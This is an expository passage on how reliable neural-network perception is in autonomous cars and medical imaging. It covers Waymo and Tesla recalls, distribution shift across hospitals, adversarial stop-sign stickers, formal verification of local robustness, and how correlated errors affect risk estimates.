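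In some later recalls, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. In the clearest example, from April 2026, an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covered 3,791 vehicles. Because the perception component had detected the water, this was a controller error, of a kind that verification is well suited to finding. An engineer could specify that the car must not enter water labelled as possibly impassable, and check the controller against that property. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by keeping cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

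### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The cars were designed not to obstruct buses. After the change, the software sometimes wrongly classified a waiting Waymo car as being in a bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the path.

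The software's prediction about the bus was wrong, and the controller gave it priority over a more important rule. Waymo's update, which reached every affected car by 17 November 2025, changed that priority. A verified controller could have prevented this failure by never allowing the car to pass the bus while the software recognised the flashing lights, whatever it predicted.

The update may not have solved the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the reported violations happened after the company said it had finished the fix. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo counters that it has had no school bus citations since March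 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. If the cars failed to detect the bus lights, a controller rule that depended on detecting them would not have helped.

Road works on freeways have been an even more persistent problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 on which cars entered freeway construction zones. Five were on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day near San Francisco, another sign that the errors came in clusters. Waymo attributes them to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or to both, which places the faults in perception, the controller, or both. The company updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

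After the June update, Waymo's cars again drove into closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. No one was hurt. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving throughout the country. It then issued a recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles and, as of late November, was still working on a permanent fix. Outsiders cannot tell whether the June update reduced the rate of these incidents without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

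A verified controller could have corrected the priorities and slowed the car when the software was unsure whether a lane was closed. It could do little about a zone that the perception component confidently labelled as open road. A separate source of information, such as a list of planned closures, would be a more reliable safeguard in that case. Waymo had already begun to use such lists more after the spring incidents, but they would not help with an unplanned closure.

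The second recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily hid the officer from view. An instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. If the software dropped the instruction because it could no longer detect the officer, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where software discarded useful history. A controller can guard against this by keeping the last instruction in force until there is good evidence that it has ended, and a proof can check that it does so. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

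### A child in Santa Monica

A collision can happen even when the perception system labels everything correctly. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car detected the child as soon as she came into view and braked from about 17 miles per hour to below 6. Using its model of an attentive human driver, Waymo estimated that a person would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

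Both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. If Waymo's account is right, the classifier and the emergency braking both worked well, and the remaining question is whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school. The controller sets that speed before there is any child to detect. A verified controller could allow for people hidden behind parked vehicles, because the relation between speed and braking distance is well understood. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. The designers would still have to decide how likely a hidden child is and what speed is slow enough.

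### Tesla and driver assistance

Most of NHTSA's largest investigations in this field concern driver-assistance systems. IIHS warns that supervising these systems is monotonous, which can weaken drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust them too much. Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this to the number of Teslas on the road, not necessarily to a higher risk per mile. Outsiders lack the mileage data to calculate Tesla's risk per mile, as they do for most robotaxi companies.

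NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot system in August 2021, after several cars using it crashed into stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA closed the case in April 2024 but immediately opened another to examine whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash.

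In these crashes, the software failed to respond to something in the road and the driver failed to notice. The driver was part of the control system, and Tesla's measures for keeping drivers attentive were too weak. A verified controller could time the alerts, as in one of the examples in Calinescu and colleagues' work, but it would need realistic figures for how often drivers respond. Even then, it could not get a driver to look up in time if the warning came a second before impact.

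In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with the company's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. A car may run a red light because it labelled the light green, or it may recognise the red light and still fail to stop. Only the second is clearly a controller error, and a driver's complaint rarely contains enough information to tell the two apart.

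In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It set out to examine whether Tesla's system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, which is a question about abstention. If the perception component signals poor visibility, the controller can slow down or hand over to the driver, and engineers can verify that the controller does so. But if glare causes the component to confidently label the road as empty, the controller gets no warning. Four crashes cannot show how often that happens, because nobody has counted the miles that Teslas drove safely through glare and fog.

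## Laboratory tests under changed conditions and altered inputs

Accident records rarely show what a classifier would have done if one thing had been different. The Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust, for example, do not show whether the software would have handled the same road on a clear day. In a controlled test, researchers can change the hospital, the weather or the surface of a sign, keep everything else as similar as possible, and measure the classifier's performance again.

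Most of these tests concern distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. The order-book networks that scored worse on American shares than on Finnish ones are one example. In medicine and transport, researchers have also identified some of the features that cause the networks' errors.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

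In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

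A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images to detect pneumonia had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The misleading cue was the hospital each image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were an obvious clue, but most parts of the image contained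 some information about its source.

When the researchers tested the pneumonia network on one hospital at a time, which made this cue useless, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The network therefore performed about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals, and the score of 0.931 had overstated its performance.

To confirm the explanation, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. Only the split between the hospitals varied:

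| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, networks scored higher at the hospitals that supplied their training data but lower at other hospitals. A developer who compared only the scores from the training hospitals would have chosen the network that performed worst in Indiana.

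A network built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different makers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so the make of the machine was a weak clue to the diagnosis.

An extreme case arose during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. A network could then learn to use any difference between the collections as a sign of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way on 408 positive images, mostly from publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from NIH. The networks did very well on new images from the same collections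 but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

The cues included left and right markers, the position of the shoulders and the brightness of the image borders. In one test, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, leaving the lungs in both unchanged. The network's estimated odds of Covid-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The test used only one pair of images, so the exact figures mean little.

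A network can score well at a second hospital without having learned to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that some cues, such as how patients were positioned, were similar in both their datasets. A network that relies on positioning can pass an external test and still fail at a third hospital where staff position patients differently.

### Current medical models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge and varied collection of images, and adapt it to a particular diagnosis. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, tested six such models on microscope slides of 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour and similar-looking conditions. They trained the final classifiers on 835 slides stained at one London hospital. They then tested them on 280 more slides from that hospital and on 813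 slides from 74 institutions, all scanned on the same type of machine. These are the average accuracies across the 14 diagnoses for four of the models and for ResNet50, an older type of network:

| Model | Home hospital | Many hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The best foundation models lost far less accuracy than the older network, but UNI-v2's error rate still rose from about 6% to 16%. The main suspected cause is colour variation. Laboratories use the same two dyes but get different shades, as the team showed by sending slices of the same tumours to 30 hospitals for staining. However, the two test sets contained different patients, so harder cases could explain some of the increase in errors.

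A second experiment avoided this weakness by scanning the same slides on three machines and training a classifier on each set of scans. TITAN and UNI-v2 each had about the same accuracy whichever scanner had produced the training images. Several other models did noticeably worse when the training and test scanners differed. Adding just 121 slides from other hospitals to the training set significantly improved three of the six foundation models, including UNI-v2.

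Foundation models can still pick up the kind of cue that Zech and colleagues found. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an evaluation in which researchers could tell which hospital a slide came from with 93% to 99% accuracy, using the output of nine out of ten pathology models. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on top of six current models while gradually strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. As the link grew stronger, accuracy fell on a test set without it, in most cases substantially. A standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals was not a dependable remedy, because it lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations.

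A model can also mistake signs of one disease for evidence of another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease to a chest X-ray that had shown none. When they added a lung mass, a foundation model called Ark+ also raised its scores for all the other diseases tested, including hernia, by 20 to 58 percentile points. A lung mass is no reason to suspect a hernia, but some of the other increases may have been justified, because radiologists found that the generator often enlarged the heart as well.

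### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Some models perform nearly as well at a new hospital. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports that the AUC of recent chest X-ray models fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points at new institutions. A review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, describes a commercial tool for finding prostate cancer whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, while its sensitivity and specificity each fell by only one percentage point.

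AUC measures only how well a network ranks images. To act on a score, a system also needs a threshold above which it counts the disease as present, and that threshold may not transfer to another hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. The better network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because panels of radiologists had labelled those images more carefully.

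At the thresholds set on NIH data, though, the same network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it flagged one of 121 cases. It still scored patients with oedema higher than most other patients, but almost all the scores were now below the threshold. A controller that acted on the label would have treated nearly every patient with oedema as not having it.

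The error can also go the other way. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models moved between datasets mostly kept their sensitivity but raised more false alarms. A hospital therefore needs local images with known diagnoses to correct the threshold. For a rare disease, collecting enough of them may take a long time.

### Darkness, rain and fog

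Road researchers run similar tests on object detectors, networks that draw a box around each car, person or sign and label it. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) took detectors trained on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. Detectors scored higher for finding objects and lower for false detections. One detector's score was about 25% lower in rain than in clear weather, 23% lower in snow and 53% lower at night, but fog had little effect.

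Darkness was therefore a bigger problem than bad weather for these detectors. But a car maker would normally include night scenes in the training data, so the 53% shows what happens when a condition is missing from training, rather than how badly detectors in cars on sale perform in the dark. A car can also measure darkness easily, so its controller can slow it down at night without any help from the detector.

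The small effect of fog is more surprising, but it would be risky to generalise from it because fog can be thin or thick and good test images are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one widely used set of real foggy scenes has only 101 images. Researchers often add artificial fog to clear photographs instead. This changes only the fog, whereas real photographs taken in different weather usually also show different streets and traffic. But artificial fog leaves out other effects of real fog, such as water on the lens.

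*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also explores a possible remedy: using a different confidence threshold in each kind of weather. Lowering the threshold in rain recovers objects that the detector found but scored too low, but also increases false detections. It cannot recover objects that the detector did not find at all.

### Stickers on stop signs

Weather can change a network's inputs, but people can also alter them on purpose to cause a wrong output. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. In 2018, researchers showed that printed stickers could stop a neural network from recognising a stop sign that a human driver would still recognise easily. They designed the stickers using the network they wanted to fool, and reported success rates of 63.5% against that network and 18.9% against others.

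Both figures come from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether this and two later sticker designs worked on cars that people can buy. The researchers used four recent car models from leading brands and two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. They did not have access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using publicly available networks.

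The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, with three trials each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and never in the other two. The stickers therefore prevented recognition in 6.7% of trials, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on networks other than the ones used to design the stickers.

The cars differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. One came from the 2018 attack design, which had the lowest reported success rate, while the design with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never worked. So a car maker can't use published success rates to tell whether its own product is vulnerable.

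Wang and colleagues also tried each combination only three times. A sticker that failed all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They ran all the tests on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, and a car has less time to recognise a sign at higher speeds.

### How remembering a sign changes the result

The researchers showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there, and cleared it from memory only after passing the spot.

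A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work every time the car could recognise the sign, because the car remembers the sign after recognising it once. If the car has *n* independent chances to recognise the sign and the sticker defeats each with probability *p*, the sign stays hidden with probability *p*ⁿ. With ten chances, a sticker that works 90% of the time hides the sign on only 35% of approaches, and one that works half of the time almost never hides it.

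Memory has the opposite effect on a fake sign. If the car has a 10% chance of accepting the fake each time it sees it, the chance that it does so at least once in ten sightings is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Memory also makes accidental misreadings last longer. A car that briefly misreads an advertisement as a speed limit may keep the wrong limit until it has passed the advertisement. Designers can reduce this risk by making the car recognise a sign several times before storing it, but that makes real signs easier to hide.

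The calculation exaggerates the benefit of memory if the chances are not independent. A sticker that fools the software in one video frame will probably fool it in the next, because the two frames look almost the same. Even so, when Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of some earlier attacks to allow for memory, success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

They suggest that memory may be a major reason why so few of the stickers worked on real cars. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without memory recognised the stop sign in every test, while the car that the stickers fooled did have memory. Differences between the cars' networks probably matter at least as much.

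### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels

A system that could tell when an input was unlike its training data could abstain. Engineers can look for such inputs by comparing new images with the training set, but a network may still label an unfamiliar image correctly or a familiar-looking one incorrectly. Chapagai and colleagues found that the parts of the image that most influenced their networks often changed at a new hospital. The direction of the change depended on the disease and the network, so detecting a change would not show whether the labels had become less reliable.

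They therefore tested something more directly useful, which was whether a run-time check could pick out the wrong labels at hospitals that had supplied no training images. In Hanoi, one network flagged 1,160 findings as present, and 56.6% of these flags were wrong. The check kept the half of the flags with scores furthest above the threshold, which lowered the share of wrong flags to 42.1%. Those percentages imply roughly these counts:

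| | Rejected by the check | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 413 | 244 | 657 |
| Correct flags | 167 | 336 | 503 |

The check missed 37% of the wrong flags and rejected 33% of the correct ones. A stricter check would miss fewer wrong flags but reject more correct ones. The current check is accurate enough to help a radiologist decide which images to look at first, but not nearly accurate enough for a system that acts alone.

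The researchers had hoped to improve the check with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network. Adding this information to the confidence score brought almost no improvement anywhere, even though a highlight outside the chest might seem to be a good warning of an error. In Hanoi, the added information made the check slightly worse for one of the networks.

A system can also monitor its recent accuracy. Fan and Lin's robot does this over the latest 1,000 cases and treats a fall below 90% as a sign of distribution shift. This works only if the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions. A robot can quickly detect whether another robot crossed its path, but a firm medical diagnosis may take months.

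### From a test score to a risk

These experiments show that a failure can happen, and sometimes why, but not how often it will happen in use. That depends on how common the conditions are:

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition)

A detector's overall miss rate depends on how often it meets each condition. If it misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 6% at night, it misses 2.4% overall when 10% of its encounters with pedestrians are at night, and 4% when half are. A laboratory test can estimate the miss rate in each condition, but the mix of conditions has to come from records of real driving. No such record exists for altered signs, and their number could change quickly if people started altering them. Proofs of local robustness do not supply these frequencies either, since they concern small changes to particular inputs.

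Lower accuracy also does not always lead to worse actions. Fan and Lin simulated their robot in surroundings unlike its training data. Its network was right 68.6% of the time, and the robot avoided a collision in 78.6% of moves. When they replaced the network with random guesses, accuracy fell to 50.1%, but the robot avoided a collision in 81.2% of moves.

The kind of error the network made explains this result. In Fan and Lin's example of a shifted environment, the network missed 1,200 of 1,300 collisions, and the robot moved on whenever the network predicted no collision. Random guessing would flag about half the real dangers, so the robot would stop for more of them. It would also stop for about half the harmless encounters, and in the simulation each move took about a fifth longer. Neither version reached the 90% that Fan and Lin required.

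## What mathematics can prove about a classifier and its repeated errors

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, while a laboratory test covers only the ones researchers try. Engineers have long used such proofs for critical software, but with a perception network they get stuck on the first step, which is to state exactly what the network should do.

### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

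Formal verification requires a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is only that the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised the question of what the specification would be for car software that distinguishes humans from other objects. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of three million numbers. The specification would have to define which of these lists show a person, including a person in a wheelchair or one half hidden behind a van.

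*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tried to write part of a definition of a pedestrian in formal logic. The definition relied on other concepts that also had to be defined in terms of pixels. Nobody could define those concepts, so the definition remained incomplete. If engineers could complete it, they could program it directly and would have little need for a neural network.

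Specifying which inputs the network should handle is just as hard. *CAMUS* (2019) notes that every grid of colour values is technically an image, but few such grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. The paper proposes using a simulator, because its settings specify where each pedestrian is. Engineers can then try to prove that a car avoids every simulated pedestrian, but the proof does not cover real pedestrians who look different from the simulated ones.

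The difficulty mostly disappears when a network's inputs are measurements with a clear meaning. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Katz and colleagues checked 42 of the networks for one property and proved that none of them ever advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast.

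Even with such clear inputs, a specification can be wrong. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A third property also failed, but in that case a network was at fault. The counterexample confirmed that its output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace.

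These proofs take the measured distance, angles and speeds as given. If a camera and a second network supplied the distance and got it wrong, the advice could be correct for the reported distance and still cause a collision.

### Local robustness and a two-unit example

For images, researchers mostly prove a property that does not require a definition of the object. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, explain that this is why the field has concentrated on local robustness, which means that no change below a stated size to a given input changes its label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual definition. Let *f* be a network that computes a score for each class, *x* an image and ε the size of the allowed change. The network is locally robust at *x* if

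for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, argmax *f*(*x*′) = argmax *f*(*x*).

Here argmax means the class with the highest score. Researchers often measure the change by the largest difference in any one pixel. If ε is 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than 2. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each of which could then take up to five values. That allows up to 5³⁰⁷², or roughly 10²¹⁴⁷, images, too many to test one by one.

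A verifier instead calculates limits on the scores that cover all the altered images together. Most units in the networks it handles compute a weighted sum *z* of their inputs and output ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A tiny network, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, shows the method. Its only input, *x*, is the change in one pixel's brightness, and it has two hidden units:

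*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*).

Suppose the score for "pedestrian" is always 1.5 and the score for "no pedestrian" is *h*₁ + *h*₂. For the unchanged image, *x* = 0, so the scores are 1.5 and 0 and the label is "pedestrian". The verifier has to show that the label stays the same for every *x* from −1 to 1.

The simplest method finds a range for each unit separately. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this doesn't prove robustness. The limit is too loose because the two units can never both equal 1.

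A better method bounds each unit from above with a straight line. When *x* is between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is never more than (1 + *x*)/2 and *h*₂ is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which is below 1.5, so the label cannot change. The lines work better than the ranges because they account for both units depending on the same *x*.

The verifier can also split the problem into cases. If *x* is positive, *h*₂ is zero and the sum is *x*. If *x* is negative, *h*₁ is zero and the sum is −*x*. Either way, the sum is at most 1. If the allowed change were 2 instead of 1, the same cases would lead to a counterexample at *x* = 2, where the "no pedestrian" score is 2 and the network misses the pedestrian.

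In a deep network, the linear bounds loosen with each layer, so the verifier has to split some units into cases to tighten them. The best current tools combine the two methods.

### NP-completeness and the 2026 competition

Each ReLU unit has two cases, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. The aircraft networks have 300 units each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may try all of them. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), without ReLUs or similar functions the problem reduces to linear programming, for which fast methods exist.

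Katz and colleagues proved that the problem with ReLUs is NP-complete. The exact question is whether some input that meets given linear constraints produces an output that meets others, for example whether any slightly altered image gets a different label. It is easy to check a proposed answer by running the network on that input. To show that finding one can be hard, they translated a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

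*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃).

The value *y* for a clause equals 1 if at least one of its statements is true and 0 if none is. The *y* values for all *n* clauses add up to *n* only if the variables satisfy every clause. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, as well as thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found flaws in the original proof but confirmed the result, and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

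NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the units, the limits determined the rest. Their hardest property still took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more.

Verifiers have improved much since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions about the same aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement. The main track had 3,373 questions about many kinds of network, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 92%.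 α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of the largest network, which had 138 million weights, although some of those properties allowed changes to only a few pixels.

Participants proposed the questions and chose which ones to include, so the 94% does not mean that 94% of networks in use are verifiable. The tools did much worse on some networks, including three traffic-sign classifiers that were about 82% to 96% accurate on German signs. The 45 questions about these classifiers covered nine photographs, each with five sizes of change. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. Nine photographs are too few to estimate how often such classifiers are fragile, but they show that a classifier with 96% accuracy can easily fail this test.

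Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but it then usually labels fewer images correctly. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained in this way on two public collections of small photographs. The last column is the share of test images that the network labelled correctly and for which the verifier also proved robustness:

| Photographs | Largest change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
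|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images in the first row, so the true share of correct and robust labels could be as high as about 73%.

Verifiers are programs and may contain bugs, so a claimed proof can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no such check for a proof. On 200 questions about image networks called vision transformers, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The organisers penalised ten of its answers to other questions. A false proof would be hard to detect in this set because its designers had removed most of the cases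 with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

The mathematical model of a network also differs from the running program. Alberti and colleagues point out that most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although the program rounds its numbers. Software may also rescale an image before the network receives it, and the proof has to account for that step.

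### Robust but useless

A network that labels every image "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust in the sense that no change to an image can alter its label. For this reason, *Beyond Robustness* (2021) uses "stability" for an unchanging label and "robustness" for a label that is both stable and correct. This definition rules out the useless network, but engineers can apply it only to images whose correct label they already know.

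Requiring robustness everywhere doesn't help either. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any classifier of real-valued inputs that uses at least two labels fails to be locally robust somewhere, however small ε is. If we gradually change an input labelled "pedestrian" into one labelled "no pedestrian", the label must switch at some point, and there an arbitrarily small change is enough to flip it.

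Engineers therefore prove robustness to very small changes in chosen images, usually from a test set. Even changes meant to be realistic are very small. In one set of competition questions, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 45 miles per hour covers in half a millionth of a second. These proofs do not cover nightfall, or a sticker that changes a few pixels a lot.

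The proofs are still useful for finding fragile labels, and DeepDECS can use a robustness check at run time to help decide how far to trust a label. But the proofs alone cannot establish properties of the whole system, because engineers also need to know how often the labels are wrong and how the errors follow one another.

### A thousand decisions

A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time sounds very reliable. If it makes an error with probability *p* at each decision, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* decisions is

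1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a classifier has a 0.1% chance of error on each decision and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is about 63%. A camera system that produces ten labels a second makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds.

As with the stickers on stop signs, errors in successive video frames are rarely independent. Suppose that 0.1% of labels are wrong overall, as before, but that a wrong label has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Errors then come in runs that last ten frames on average. The expected number of wrong labels in 1,000 frames is still one, but the risks are very different:

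| In 1,000 frames | Independent errors | Errors in runs of about ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong labels | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one wrong label | 63% | 10% |
| Chance of three wrong labels in a row | 1 in a million | 8% |

If a single wrong label can cause an accident, runs of errors make the system safer, since the same number of errors falls into fewer episodes. But designers often protect against single errors by making the controller wait and look again, so that it makes a mistake only if, for example, three labels in a row are wrong. With independent errors, this reduces the risk from 63% to one in a million. With runs, it reduces the risk only from 10% to 8%. When errors come in runs, an engineer who assumed independence would overestimate the danger of acting on one label and greatly underestimate the danger of acting after three.

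Runs of errors can also come from conditions that last much longer than a few frames. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that estimates an aircraft's heading on a taxiway. The network was right for 91.25% of images in bright light but only 53.87% in the dark. If half the journeys are in the dark, the average error rate is about 27%, and an engineer who assumed independent errors would put the chance of three errors in a row at 2.1%. Calculating the chance separately for each condition gives about 0.07% in bright light and 9.8% in the dark, an average of 4.9%.

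Watson and colleagues therefore use separate error rates for each condition. This accounts for errors caused by darkness in general, but their model still draws the error at each step independently, given the condition and the aircraft's position. If a particular shadow causes the network to make errors for several seconds, the model will overestimate how much repeated observations help.

More cameras don't necessarily solve the problem, since the same glare may affect all of them. A different kind of sensor is more likely to fail at different times than the cameras do, as with the Doppler check in the blood-draw robot. Engineers can count how often both sensors are wrong at once instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

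### How much testing is enough

The limit of about 3/*n* on serious injuries in the blood-draw trial comes from a short calculation. Suppose that engineers want to show that a system's failure rate is below *p*, and it completes *n* independent trials without failing. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of such a perfect record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, they need enough trials to bring this down to 5%:

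(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The last step approximates ln 0.05 as −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) as −*p*. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

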